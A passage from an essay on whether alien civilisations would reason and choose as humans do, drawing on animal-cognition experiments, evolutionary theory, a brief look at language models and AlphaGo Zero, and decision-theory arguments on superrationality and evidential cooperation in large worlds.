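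Most of this dispute is about how often human-like intelligence evolves. The answer matters for estimating how many civilisations there are, but the contact case assumes that another species has already built a radio telescope, even if Lineweaver is right that this almost never happens. To predict how that species would act, we need to know which other traits tend to come with the ability to build one, and on Earth only humans have that ability.

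The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020) that alien animals will behave in some familiar ways because they face familiar problems, such as finding food and avoiding being eaten. He also argues that a species with advanced technology would almost certainly be social. We can defend this second claim without mentioning humans, since building a radio telescope takes more knowledge and labour than a solitary animal is likely to have. But we can't predict how a species would treat strangers just from knowing that it is social, because ants, wolves and humans are all social and treat strangers very differently.

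### Predicting from the theory of natural selection

Some biologists would rather not extrapolate from Earth's animals at all. One writes in The Conversation's *What evolutionary theory can teach us about the appearance of aliens* that although eyes and limbs evolved many times on Earth, they might not appear even once elsewhere, a claim Lineweaver could accept.

In *Darwin's aliens*, Levin, Scott and colleagues (2019) start from the theory of natural selection. They argue that aliens would also undergo it, and that complex life elsewhere would probably arise as it did here, through major transitions, in which individuals that used to reproduce separately join into a new kind of individual. Single cells did this when they formed the first multicellular bodies. Such transitions require extreme conditions, because the members would otherwise do better by competing. The cells of a human body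 cooperate so closely largely because they all descend from one fertilised egg and have almost the same genes.

This matters because we tend to picture the distant civilisation as a single agent. Humans have not merged into one individual, so the members of a human civilisation can want different things. If the alien astronomers' ancestors had gone through one more major transition than ours, whole colonies might reproduce as units, and "the civilisation decided" might be literally true of them. Levin and colleagues' theory describes what either arrangement would require, but we can't infer which one a civilisation has from the fact that it built a radio telescope.

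Overcoming Bias' *How Do Aliens Differ?* proposes guessing how aliens differ from us by looking for features in which humans are near one end of a range, because most other species must then lie on the same side of us. For example, humans became apex predators, which no other animal hunts. No species can be higher in a food chain, so the ancestors of aliens were probably, on average, more afraid of being eaten than ours were. If such fears last, other civilisations should tend to be more cautious than we are about answering strangers.

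This gives us a reason we lacked earlier to think that humans are unusual in some respect. But as the post notes, predators may tend to be more intelligent, in which case most species that build telescopes would also have been apex predators, and humans would not differ from them in this way. Our ancestors were also prey for millions of years before they became hunters, so it is unclear whether humans are at an extreme in how fearful they are.

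### Why selection need not produce rational choosers

Natural selection favours whatever behaviour spreads the genes behind it, and that behaviour may come from inconsistent preferences or false beliefs. Selection therefore doesn't directly support the likeness premise, as it might if irrational creatures always died out.

Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food to survive the night. One bush always provides 8 units. Another provides either 12 or nothing, with equal chances. A bird with an empty stomach will die if it chooses the first bush and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the second, so selection favours the second, though it provides less food on average. If the bird has already eaten 3 units, the first bush brings it to 11 and guarantees survival, so selection favours the first. An observer who did not know how much the bird had eaten would think its choices were inconsistent.

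Some inconsistencies are harder to explain away. In an experiment Thomas Waite published in 2001, grey jays chose between raisins placed at different depths inside tubes. They preferred one raisin at 28 centimetres to two at 42 centimetres, and two at 42 centimetres to three at 56 centimetres. A consistent chooser with these preferences would also prefer the one raisin to the three, but none of the jays did.

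Philosophers often argue that a chooser that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would lose out, because someone could lead it through a circle of trades and charge it a little each time. Wild jays aren't offered such trades, so their inconsistent choices may have little effect on how many offspring they raise. A quick rule that compares two options at a time may even serve a jay better than careful calculation, which takes time and energy. Humans also make inconsistent choices of this kind, although they and birds last shared an ancestor about 310 million years ago. Both may do so because quick rules are useful to any animal with a limited brain, but they could also have inherited the tendency from that ancestor.

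Selection also does not reliably produce accurate beliefs, as Stich pointed out in his reply to Dennett. If a gazelle loses 1 unit of fitness by running from a rustle in the bushes and 1,000 units by being caught by a predator, it should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.1%. As many as 999 out of 1,000 alarms could then be false. One gazelle might run because it wrongly believes that a lion is there, and another might run while correctly believing that the noise is probably the wind. Both survive, so selection does not favour the one with the accurate belief.

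Biologists can still call all of this behaviour rational, if they mean only that it helps the animal to survive or reproduce. Melis and Monsó call this "biological rationality" and point out that plants also have it. We can infer only this kind of rationality in another species from evolution alone. A working radio receiver is better evidence that its builders have accurate beliefs, at least about radio.

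Species that evolved separately might also share weaknesses. The novelist and philosopher R. Scott Bakker argues in *On Alien Philosophy* (2017) that aliens whose brains evolved under constraints like ours would be deeply puzzled by themselves. A brain has limited resources and needs most of them for the world around it, so it can track only a small part of its own activity. Bakker expects such aliens to have intuitions about their minds that they cannot reconcile with their science, and a philosophical tradition about the conflict.

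The general limit on self-knowledge is plausible for any finite mind, but Bakker's more specific predictions depend on how far alien brains have converged on ours, and Lineweaver doubts such convergence. If Bakker is right, the alien astronomers may understand the reasons for their choices no better than we understand ours, so even a sincere explanation of their silence might be wrong.

### Chimpanzees dividing raisins

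Animal experiments let us test how well we would predict a species that shares most of our evolutionary history. In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) had 11 chimpanzees play a simple form of the ultimatum game, in which people often reject unfair offers. Two chimpanzees sat in neighbouring cages, facing two trays, each with ten raisins already divided between two dishes. The first chimpanzee chose a tray by pulling it halfway. The second could pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it for a minute, after which neither got anything.

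One tray always gave the first chimpanzee eight raisins and the second two. The other varied between games.

| Alternative to the 8–2 split | How often the first chimpanzee chose 8–2 | How often the second refused 8–2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 75% | 5% |
| 2–8 | 87% | 7% |
| 8–2 (no real choice) | 100% | 11% |
| 10–0 | 54% | 14% |

Humans who play this version refuse the equivalent of two raisins most often when the other player could have offered five, and hardly ever when the only alternative was nothing. The chimpanzees refused two raisins slightly more often when the alternative was worse, but the differences were too small to mean much. They refused an offer of nothing 44% of the time. In other trials, the same animals often pulled a rod that brought them no food, so they may have accepted nothing partly out of habit.

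The chimpanzees could take account of each other's food. When they were tested alone and could walk round to the other cage afterwards, they chose the tray with more food on that side more often than chance. So they seem to have noticed what the other chimpanzee would get and not minded. But the group was small and the animals all knew each other.

Darby Proctor and colleagues later claimed that chimpanzees do share fairly in the ultimatum game. National Geographic reported that Jensen disputes this because none of Proctor's chimpanzees ever refused an offer, even though many offers were unfair. He argues that proposers have to worry about fairness only if responders might refuse.

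Whether apes reject unequal offers also depends on the situation. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021), in *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, gave responders an alternative if they turned an offer down. Both species then rejected unequal offers, and proposers tended to make fairer ones. Having an alternative could explain the rejections without a sense of fairness.

If we had predicted the chimpanzees' choices from what we ourselves would find rational, we would probably have expected the second chimpanzee to refuse two raisins out of ten. The economists' model of a purely selfish player, which predicts human choices badly, would have done much better. Here an abstract principle predicted behavior better than introspection did, even for one of our closest living relatives. However, the result shows only that the chimpanzees' choices fit the principle, since a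 hungry animal that reached for any food in sight without reasoning would also accept two raisins.

### When a clue turns out to be worthless

We learn more about an animal's reasoning by watching how it changes its mind. Melis and Monsó distinguish two ways in which new evidence can count against a belief. It can give a reason to believe the opposite, as when a gazelle that believes a waterhole is safe hears a suspicious rustle. It can also give a reason to drop the belief without supporting the opposite, as when you learn that the friend who told you it was raining is unreliable. Philosophers call this second kind of evidence an undermining defeater.

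Melis and Monsó argue that to respond to some undermining defeaters (reasons to doubt one's evidence), an animal has to think about its evidence as well as the world, identifying something as evidence and judging that it is probably misleading. Many philosophers have held that rationality requires this ability and that only creatures with language have it. An animal that could do this without language would therefore meet even these philosophers' standard for rationality.

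Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. An experimenter hid food in one of two boxes and gave a clue pointing to one of them. After choosing a box, the chimpanzee saw or heard a clue for the other box and could choose again. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the first two experiments. In one, the weak clue was a rattle from a shaken box and the strong clue was a view of the food through glass. In the other, the weak clue was a trace of food behind a box and the strong clue was a rattle.

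In both experiments, the fifteen chimpanzees changed their choice significantly more often when the weak clue came first. A chimpanzee that always trusted its eyes over its ears would have chosen wrongly in the second experiment, where the sound was the better clue.

404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes two further experiments on how chimpanzees kept track of clues. When the experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, the chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over an empty one, so they had not forgotten the weak clue. They were also more likely to change their minds after a new kind of clue than when the experimenter shook the same box twice.

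*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract by the same research group, describes the last experiment, which tested how chimpanzees respond to undermined evidence. Twenty-two chimpanzees first chose a box because they saw what looked like food through blurry glass or heard something rattle. The experimenter then showed them that it was a picture of an apple glued to a screen, or took a stone out of the rattling box. In control trials, the screen turned out to be clear, or the experimenter took out a leaf, which could not have made the noise. The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often when their clue had been undermined, and the effect was about the same for sights and sounds.

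Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, are sympathetic to the idea that animals reflect on their reasons, but they doubt that existing experiments show it. They discuss a study in which dogs learned to ignore a person who had pointed to empty containers. The dogs might have thought that this person was unreliable, or they might have stopped associating that person's pointing with food, as they would with any signal that wasn't followed by food. The dogs learned through repeated disappointments, and the test involved the same person and gesture, so the results fit both explanations.

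They think essentially the same complaint applies to the new chimpanzee experiments, because the second clue made the first one irrelevant instead of merely casting doubt on it. This seems fair for the stone trials, since a chimpanzee that sees a stone come out of the box may simply replace "food there" with "stone there", without considering how good a clue the rattle had been. The leaf trials rule out the even simpler explanation that chimpanzees switch whenever the experimenter takes something out of the box, but they don't show that the animals were thinking about evidence.

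A test that avoided part of this problem gave a negative result. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) showed 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-old children two people indicating where a reward was hidden. One person was always right and the other was right half the time. Both people switched to a new kind of signal twice, so a subject that had judged the second person unreliable should have distrusted that person's new signals from the first one. None of the three groups treated the two people differently. When subjects could later choose between the two people, they picked the reliable one 49.78% of the time, as expected from guessing.

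All three groups followed both people less as the test went on. They may have concluded that neither could be trusted, or just become unsure what to do. The children's results are a reason not to read much into the failure, since two-year-olds usually grow up able to judge whom to trust.

Chimpanzees may know when they are guessing. In the experiments in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), chimpanzees chose one of two cups and could then exchange their choice for a smaller but certain reward. They exchanged more often if they had been unable to see where the food went.

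In these two sets of results, chimpanzees weigh clues about where food is much as we would, but accept divisions of it that many of us would refuse. So a species can form beliefs as we do without treating others as we do. This is a problem for anyone who supports the likeness premise with evidence about how a species forms beliefs, and then uses the premise to predict how that species would treat strangers.

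### How much our relatives can tell us

Humans are not the only species known to revise their beliefs when they get better evidence. Whether any other species reasons as humans do depends on how much we count as part of human reasoning. In *Two fallacies in comparisons between humans and non-humans*, Don Ross (2018) thinks people are too quick to call an ability uniquely human because they assume that if apes lack it, all other animals must too. This ignores convergent evolution. In his example, the nearest living relatives of birds are lizards, which can't fly, but bats evolved flight independently. He notes that toothed whales, elephants, parrots and crows have signals varied enough to carry a large vocabulary and grammar, although nobody has shown that they use their signals that way.

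People also assume that if animals don't do something, they can't. Apes that have learned some sign language use it mostly to ask for things, but Ross suggests that they may see no point in telling stories. Humans could keep records of how all their neighbours smell, and a dog that reasoned this way might think us stupid because we don't. Likewise, if the distant astronomers never answer, that won't show that they couldn't work out how.

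Even when an animal clearly reasons as we do, shared ancestry limits what we can infer about aliens. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* takes the chimpanzee results as a sign that our reasoning grew out of abilities the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already had. If so, the two species did not evolve the ability separately, so they count as one case rather than two.

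A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose we are unsure whether humans have some habit of reasoning because intelligence produces it or because of an accident in our ancestry. If intelligence produces it, any fairly intelligent animal might have a 90% chance of having it. If it is an accident, a chimpanzee might still have an 80% chance of having inherited it, while an octopus, whose ancestors separated from ours about 600 million years ago, might have only a 5% chance.

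| Animal tested | Change in the odds that intelligence is responsible, if the animal has the habit | Change if it lacks the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | multiply by 1.1 | divide by 2 |
| Octopus | multiply by 18 | divide by 9.5 |

These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. We learn almost nothing from finding the habit in a chimpanzee, because we would expect it either way, but we learn more from not finding it. The belief-revision experiments therefore only weakly support the likeness premise, however well the chimpanzees did. Their indifference to unfair offers is somewhat stronger evidence that our objection to such offers comes from being human, unless chimpanzees are not intelligent enough for a fair comparison.

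Dogs and pigs are more distantly related to us than chimpanzees are. Their lineage split from ours at about the same time as that of dolphins, so a positive result in Blakey's test would have been stronger evidence. In 2025 the researchers who had tested the chimpanzees were repeating the experiment with monkeys and children, and 404 Media suggested that crows and octopuses could eventually be tested too. An octopus that changed its mind when someone pulled a stone out of a rattling box would be much better evidence about aliens than any number of apes doing the same, although octopuses also have nerve cells and evolved on the same planet as us. Djorgovski argues that this shared environment must have played a large part in all convergence on Earth.

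### Artificial systems as a second case

Djorgovski suggests that artificial intelligence may already give us a second kind of intelligence to study. It runs on different materials and principles from any brain, and he calls it effectively alien. He thinks we may learn from it what to look for when we search for aliens.

Language models share no ancestors with us, but they learn by predicting text that people wrote. If we ask a model whether it would answer a signal from the stars, its reply may repeat what people have said about such signals. In that case, a reply that matches ours is poor evidence that another intelligent species would act the same way. Agreement among different models adds little, because they learn from much of the same text.

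In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder put 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models' answers were more altruistic than people's. When breaking a moral rule would have produced a better outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice.

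When the researchers compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, they found that this training had probably caused the biases that make the models differ from us. Developers choose that training, so they may be the source of these differences, and the models may have copied their similarities from us. We therefore can't learn from either how a mind with no connection to humans would choose.

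A system that learned without human examples would be better evidence. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. It found many of the standard sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and came to favor some that humans had not found. This supports the idea that different minds can reach the same solution because they face the same problem. But its designers gave it the goal of winning, so it isn't evidence of what another intelligence would want.

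## Cooperation with distant agents who reason as we do

It is hard to show that any particular species reasons as we do. Theorists of cooperation between distant agents try to avoid this problem by considering only agents who do. If the universe is large enough to contain such agents, our own choices may be evidence about theirs. The premise that they reason as we do holds because agents who reason differently are excluded.

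### The prisoner's dilemma and superrationality

The idea comes from a puzzle that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered in 1950. Albert Tucker named it the prisoner's dilemma, as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter relates in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983). Two players who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. They get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both reason this way, they get $1 each instead of $3.

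Hofstadter (1985) argues in *Metamagical Themas* that players who know each other to be fully rational should cooperate. He compares them to two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the country who divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone decides whether to cooperate, two perfect reasoners in the same position must also reach the same answer. So either both cooperate or both defect, and each player prefers that both cooperate. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

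Imperfect reasoners can still treat their own choice as evidence of what the other player will choose. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as I do with probability *p*, whichever I choose. My expected payoff is 3*p* if I cooperate and *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*, if I defect. Cooperation has the higher expected value when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, so *p* must be above 5/7, or about 0.71.

The calculation requires that someone like me would probably cooperate *given that* I do. The two players can usually agree without meeting this condition. If each defects 90% of the time for unrelated reasons, their choices match 82% of the time, but the other player still has a 90% chance of defecting when I cooperate.

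Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, counting each person's choice against all nineteen others. Each would have received $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Another player did not want a magazine to record him as a defector, and a third tossed a coin.

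None of these three cooperated for Hofstadter's reason, so they could infer little from their choices about players who were thinking only of the money. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, states the general rule that if I do something only for a certain reason, my doing it is no evidence about agents who don't care about that reason. This makes the source premise important again, because people are often wrong about why they chose something. A player who sincerely believes that Hofstadter's reason led them to cooperate may have been worried about their reputation.

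Even players who think exactly alike may not cooperate. In a game devised by the logician Bob Wolf, twenty people can each press a button and receive $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if anyone presses, those who held back get nothing. Suppose I think each of the other nineteen will independently hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 1,000*q*¹⁹ dollars on average, which is more than $100 only if *q* is above about 0.89. Hofstadter found it obvious that everyone should hold back, but Wolf said he would press. Hofstadter came to see that a slight doubt could grow, because if I hesitate, the others are probably hesitating too, which gives me a better reason to press, and they can work this out as well.

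### Evidence of an outcome and influence over it

The 5/7 calculation relies on evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good an outcome we should expect if we learned that we had taken them. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause. Joyce (2016), in *Causal decision theory*, gives the standard causal argument for defecting against a twin: "What you do won't affect what Twin does." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains the principle behind this argument, that a good decision aims at a good outcome and not at evidence of one.

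Oesterheld replies with the case of an exact copy who decides in exactly the same circumstances. If both of us decide deterministically, I can't defect while my copy cooperates, so I can't get the $5 that makes defecting look attractive. Leslie (1991) imagines having a double in the other half of the universe. To have a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone at one here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it guarantees the result as well as real causation does. A causal decision theorist can accept that the double will also throw a stone and still deny that this is a reason to throw one.

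Both sides can infer a copy's choice from their own, so they disagree more about what to do than about what we can predict. But their dispute affects how we should expect other intelligent agents to act, since those who accept causal decision theory will defect. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% chose the causal theorist's answer to Newcomb's problem, a closely related puzzle, and about 20% chose the evidential theorist's. If good reasoners on other planets are as divided as our philosophers, many of them will not cooperate.

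Critics say evidential reasoning gives absurd advice in other cases. Suppose a gene makes people both chew gum and develop fatal throat abscesses, and that gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Chewing gum is then evidence of having the gene, but avoiding it for that reason would only lose the protection. Oesterheld answers that someone who decides after reading about the gene already knows why they are deciding as they do. Their choice is therefore weak evidence about whether they have the gene, just as a wet lawn is weak evidence of rain if you know the sprinkler has been on. He adds that the choices of two similar reasoners are connected differently, because the same reasoning produces both.

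Other evidence can also make one's own choice uninformative. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' postcards and very reliably tells one of them that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. That player can learn almost nothing more by considering their own choice. This is one reason Oesterheld thinks the argument seldom applies on Earth, where we usually know something about the people we deal with.

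### Civilisations we can never contact

Oesterheld applies the argument to agents so far away that no signal will ever pass between us. He thinks the universe is probably large enough to contain many such agents, some of whom think about this kind of problem as we do. They can benefit one another if they care about what happens in distant places.

For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering may live where little suffering remains. They can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to them, or do something worth 100 units to distant agents who value art and science. Elsewhere, someone who values art may live among plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, the first agent's generosity is evidence that the second is generous too. Theorists now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

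With many players, cooperating can pay even if each player's choice is only weak evidence about any other's. In a version of the game with twenty players, cooperating gives each of the others $2, while defecting gives the defector $5. Suppose the probability that each of the others cooperates is higher by *d* if I cooperate than if I defect. By cooperating, I then expect to receive 19 × 2 × *d*, or 38*d*, dollars more from them, which exceeds the $5 I give up if *d* is above about 0.13. With a billion other players, *d* need only exceed 2.5 in a billion.

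Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains many blue balls, so by this analogy we are not betting on a tiny probability. The comparison works only if the other agents' responses are mostly independent. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that our choice was evidence about everyone, and otherwise it was evidence about no one, we would be betting on a tiny probability.

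Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld thinks this is a minor problem, partly because agents cannot all do the opposite of each other. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C act alike.

### Working out what strangers value

To benefit distant agents, we have to know roughly what they want. Oesterheld argues that almost any goal can go with the same way of making decisions, so we can't infer agents' goals from the fact that they reason as we do. For example, twenty sadists playing a game in which the prize is hours to torture someone would also do better by cooperating, if they reasoned alike. The argument for cooperation depends on agents having different goals, since agents who all wanted the same things would have little to trade.

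Oesterheld suggests starting from human values and asking whether biological and cultural evolution would tend to produce them elsewhere. For instance, psychologists have found that people think more abstractly about things that are far away. Oesterheld expects other civilisations to share this habit, because planning ahead and living in large societies both take abstract thought. To see what people value when they think this way, he looks at a set of studies in which people supported changes such as legalising marijuana mainly if they thought the changes would make society more caring and moral in 2050. He treats this as tentative evidence about what distant agents might want for us.

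He now infers other agents' values from our own, although selection no longer guarantees that those agents are like us in this respect. He recognises the danger of inventing evolutionary stories to make human values look universal. He also notes that the few humans who already accept his argument may not be typical even of humans who would accept it later.

His best answer is that we don't have to identify any particular species' values. We can favour aims that many agents probably share, or leave the decision to better-informed successors. If the values of evolved species are spread fairly evenly over a range, a guess that is wrong about one species will be right about another. If they form small, widely separated clusters, a guess that is only slightly wrong may benefit nobody. We know of only one civilisation, so we can't tell which is the case.

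### How many partners there are

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives a mathematical account of this uncertainty. Each agent has a type, which covers its values and circumstances, and uses its own type as evidence of how common each type is. A compromise benefits our type only if we expect to gain more from other types' cooperation than we expect to lose from agents of our own type helping others. Both amounts depend on how common we think the types are.

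To see how quickly the gains can shrink, suppose there are two types of agent and each agent has one unit of resources. Spending an amount on a type's values is worth the square root of that amount to that type. Each type believes that a share *q* of agents belong to the other type. If every agent spends a share *x* of its resources on the other type's values, each type expects an average benefit of (1 − *q*)√(1 − *x*) + *q*√*x* per agent. This benefit is greatest when *x* = *q*²/(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²).

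| Share believed to be of the other type | Best share to give the other type | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 33% | 20% | 12% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

The gains fall so fast because a type that expects less help also gives less. Treutlein finds that the gains fall more slowly if value grows logarithmically with resources. The second row shows what two types would believe if each followed Dawes's rule and treated its own values as one draw from the urn. Reasoning from its own case makes each type think its own values are common, which reduces the gains from cooperation.

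Agents must also choose the same compromise without discussing it. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. When either person spends *x* units on Bob's values, that spending is worth √(2*x*) to him. If each spends only on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If each spends 2 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, she gets 11 and he gets 4. If each spends 1.5 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, she gets 12 and he gets about 3.5. Both compromises are better for Alice and Bob than no cooperation, but Bob prefers the first and Alice the second.

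Treutlein suggests that agents might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. Here, it would give Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. But the solution depends on what would happen without a compromise, which Treutlein regards as an open question. He also doesn't try to explain what makes two agents' decisions depend on each other.

### Whether those who reason alike also want the same things

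In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that the decisions of agents with different values are correlated closely enough. He sketches a model of decision-making in which our choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share our values than with those of agents who don't.

Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, makes a similar case, though he now thinks DiGiovanni makes it better. Buhler argues that for two agents' decisions to match, they must accept the same decision theory, have compatible evidence, and process it in similar ways. Even one person might respond differently to the same argument on another day, in another mood, or when someone else presents it, so agents from different planets seem unlikely to make matching decisions. Buhler compares this with animals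 that look and behave exactly alike, usually because of common ancestry and only rarely because of convergent evolution. He concludes that the agents whose decisions match ours probably share our values, or have values we can't predict.

A larger universe doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that 1% of agents share our values, and that our values lose 1 unit whenever one of them cooperates and gain 0.1 units whenever any other agent does. Suppose also that our cooperating raises the probability that a like-minded agent cooperates by *s*, and the probability that any other agent does by *d*. Ignoring our own contribution, cooperating benefits our values only if 0.99 × 0.1 × *d* is greater than 0.01 × *s*, so *d* must be more than about a tenth of *s*. Having a billion times as many agents multiplies both sides by a billion, which leaves this threshold unchanged. The large number of agents in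 Oesterheld's argument can therefore make up for connections that are weak in general, but not for connections that are much weaker with agents who want different things.

Oesterheld anticipated the worry that only close copies of us would be correlated with us. He replied that very different minds can use the same decision theory, and gave the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who both reject purely causal reasoning despite having quite different values. The example shows that people with different values can share a view of decision theory. But both are humans from the same intellectual culture, so it is weak evidence about whether a being with another evolutionary history would reach the same decision for the same reasons.

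Another reply is that agents in different situations can still face the same abstract choice, such as whether to adopt a policy of compromise. Treutlein assumes that agents can commit to such a policy. If they can, the details of their later options matter less. But humans are not very good at binding their future selves, and an agent who later has to decide whether to make a large sacrifice may be in a situation that few others share.

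By considering only agents who reason as we do, Oesterheld avoids assuming that intelligent species generally do, an assumption that makes other uses of the argument circular. He needs only some such agents to exist, which is a much weaker claim. However, he doesn't know how many there are, and agents who share our view about cooperation may still disagree with us about what counts as helping or how much to give.

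We also can't select the astronomers in the contact case, since they are whoever picked up our signals. In the earlier game with the invented payoffs, suppose they make the same choice as we do with probability *p*, whichever we choose. Holding back is then worth 10*p* and striking is worth 9 − 6*p*, so holding back is better if *p* is above 9/16, or about 0.56. We can't conclude that *p* is that high just because they have a radio telescope.

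### Plans that others may already have tried

If others reason as we do, that may be a bad sign for our future. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term Great Filter for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to become a civilisation visible from far away. Part of the filter may lie ahead of us.

In an online exchange about this possibility, one participant argued that other species would probably have noticed the Fermi paradox too, and that noticing it hadn't helped them. Another asked whether the same was true of any plan we might make, since species intelligent in the way we are have probably had our ideas already, and we see no sign that those ideas saved anyone. This participant wondered whether we should rely instead on something less likely to evolve twice, such as human social and political behaviour.

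Suppose a plan saves one in ten of the civilisations that try it, and that we could see any civilisation it saved. If a hundred had tried it independently, the chance that we would see none of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Seeing none would then be strong evidence that the plan works less than one time in ten. But if intelligent life almost never evolves, perhaps nobody has tried it. A civilisation that survived by living efficiently near its home star might also be invisible to us.

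Other species could also think of relying on what is peculiar to them. This would still lead them to different plans, because each species would have different peculiarities. Knowing which of our traits are peculiar to us is a harder problem, and Kant thought it insoluble.
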